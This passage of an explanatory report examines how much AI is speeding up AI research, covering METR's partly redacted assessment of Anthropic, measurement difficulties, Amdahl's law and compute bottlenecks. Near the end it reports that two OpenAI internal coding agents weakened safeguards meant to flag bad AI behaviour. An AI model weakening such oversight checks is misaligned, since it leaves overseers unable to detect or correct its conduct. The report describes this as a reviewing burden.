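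Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled much. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the main point.

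METR disclosed that it took no payment other than free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing between capabilities and safety, and that criticising the redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

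The private evidence differed from what Anthropic had told the public. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

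Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster research progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI plausibly explains the difference. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 times that rate from 2. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, judged that the company had already crossed it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's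 early warning threshold.

### Why measurement is getting harder

On 20 November, METR followed the assessment with results from its own tests of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, a problem METR had encountered repeatedly over the year.

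Hard tasks are in short supply. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it usually can't. If the model solves nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but put no useful upper limit on it. In April, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, partly because METR also needs to know how long they take a person. Anthropic's internal benchmarks have a similar problem because its models are nearing the maximum scores.

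Experiments with people have become harder too. METR used to randomly assign software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare how long they took. METR (2026) reported in February that this no longer gave reliable results. Some developers declined to work without AI, so the remaining volunteers were probably those who gained least from it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how many hours to count toward each task.

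METR noted in July that reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems favour successes, and that it is hard to say how much human effort each contribution would have replaced. Such reports are therefore no substitute for a controlled experiment. InnovationEval had a different problem, because newer models had probably read the answer.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a perfect measurement of tasks would leave open how much faster the research goes. Suppose the student's project takes ten days. Six go on reading, coding and analysis, which an agent can do ten times faster, and four go on waiting for training runs and for the colleague's review. With the agent, the project takes $0.6 + 4 = 4.6$ days, so it goes about 2.2 times faster, not ten times. This is Amdahl's law again. With $f$ for the share of the time that agents speed up and $s$ for the speed-up, the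 overall factor is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

| Share sped up, $f$ | Overall speed-up if $s = 10$ | Overall speed-up if those tasks take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |

With $f = 0.6$, an agent that works infinitely fast is only slightly better than one that works ten times faster. With the ten-times-faster agent, the student spends 87% of the shorter project waiting. OpenAI likewise says of its own figures that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

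The student could cut the waiting by running all ten experiments at once, but that needs more processors. Compute limits AI companies in the same way. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents. Other work also fills spare capacity quickly. When OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

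Economists often describe production with a formula in which one input can partly replace another. In a simple version, research output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is compute. Doubling labour alone then multiplies output by only 1.41. The real gain could be larger or smaller. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and so need less compute, but beyond some point they still have to run experiments.

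This distinction between labour and output helps explain why estimates from the same company can look contradictory. Anthropic's staff were producing about eight times as much code as before. In a METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa reasons that if researchers had previously spent half their time on work other than coding, and research needed the two in fixed proportions, they could use at most twice as much code. Since they wrote far more than that, either extra code can partly substitute for other work, or much of it is less valuable than the old code.

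Kwa favours the first explanation and estimates that AI speeds up researchers' labour by a factor of more than 2. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI helps more with low-stakes code, gives 2.33 to 2.66. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa lists ways the estimate could be wrong. AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same function. It may speed people up more than 20 times on code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable and that they wouldn't have written before. Researchers may also be writing some of the code for fun. When Anthropic released Mythos, it put the effect of AI on its research and development as a whole at "well short of" a factor of 2. This is compatible with Kwa's figure because researchers who work faster still have to share the same computers.

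Surveying researchers is easier but not obviously better. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes an Anthropic staff survey because the company didn't make clear what the question was or how long people spent answering it. In OpenAI's November survey, which had a more concrete question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of the team can do as much with agents as the whole team can without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, this estimate relies on a hypothetical choice.

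Review is another limit, because a researcher with five agents receives five sets of results, and errors like the bug in the student's script take time to find. At OpenAI, people also have to watch what the agents do to the company's systems. In October the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Automated checks can do some of this work, but somebody has to verify that they are reliable.

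The usual reply to these limits is that $f$ is not fixed. In the table, raising $f$ from 0.6 to 0.9 has a far larger effect than making the agents faster at what they already do. OpenAI's data give some evidence that $f$ can rise, since agents moved during 2026 from mostly writing code to watching runs and fixing infrastructure, which used to take up other people's time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no visible bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further.

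The last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first six tenths. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The overall speed of the work depends more on how soon that changes than on another doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's information about bottlenecks is probably the most direct evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted the details.
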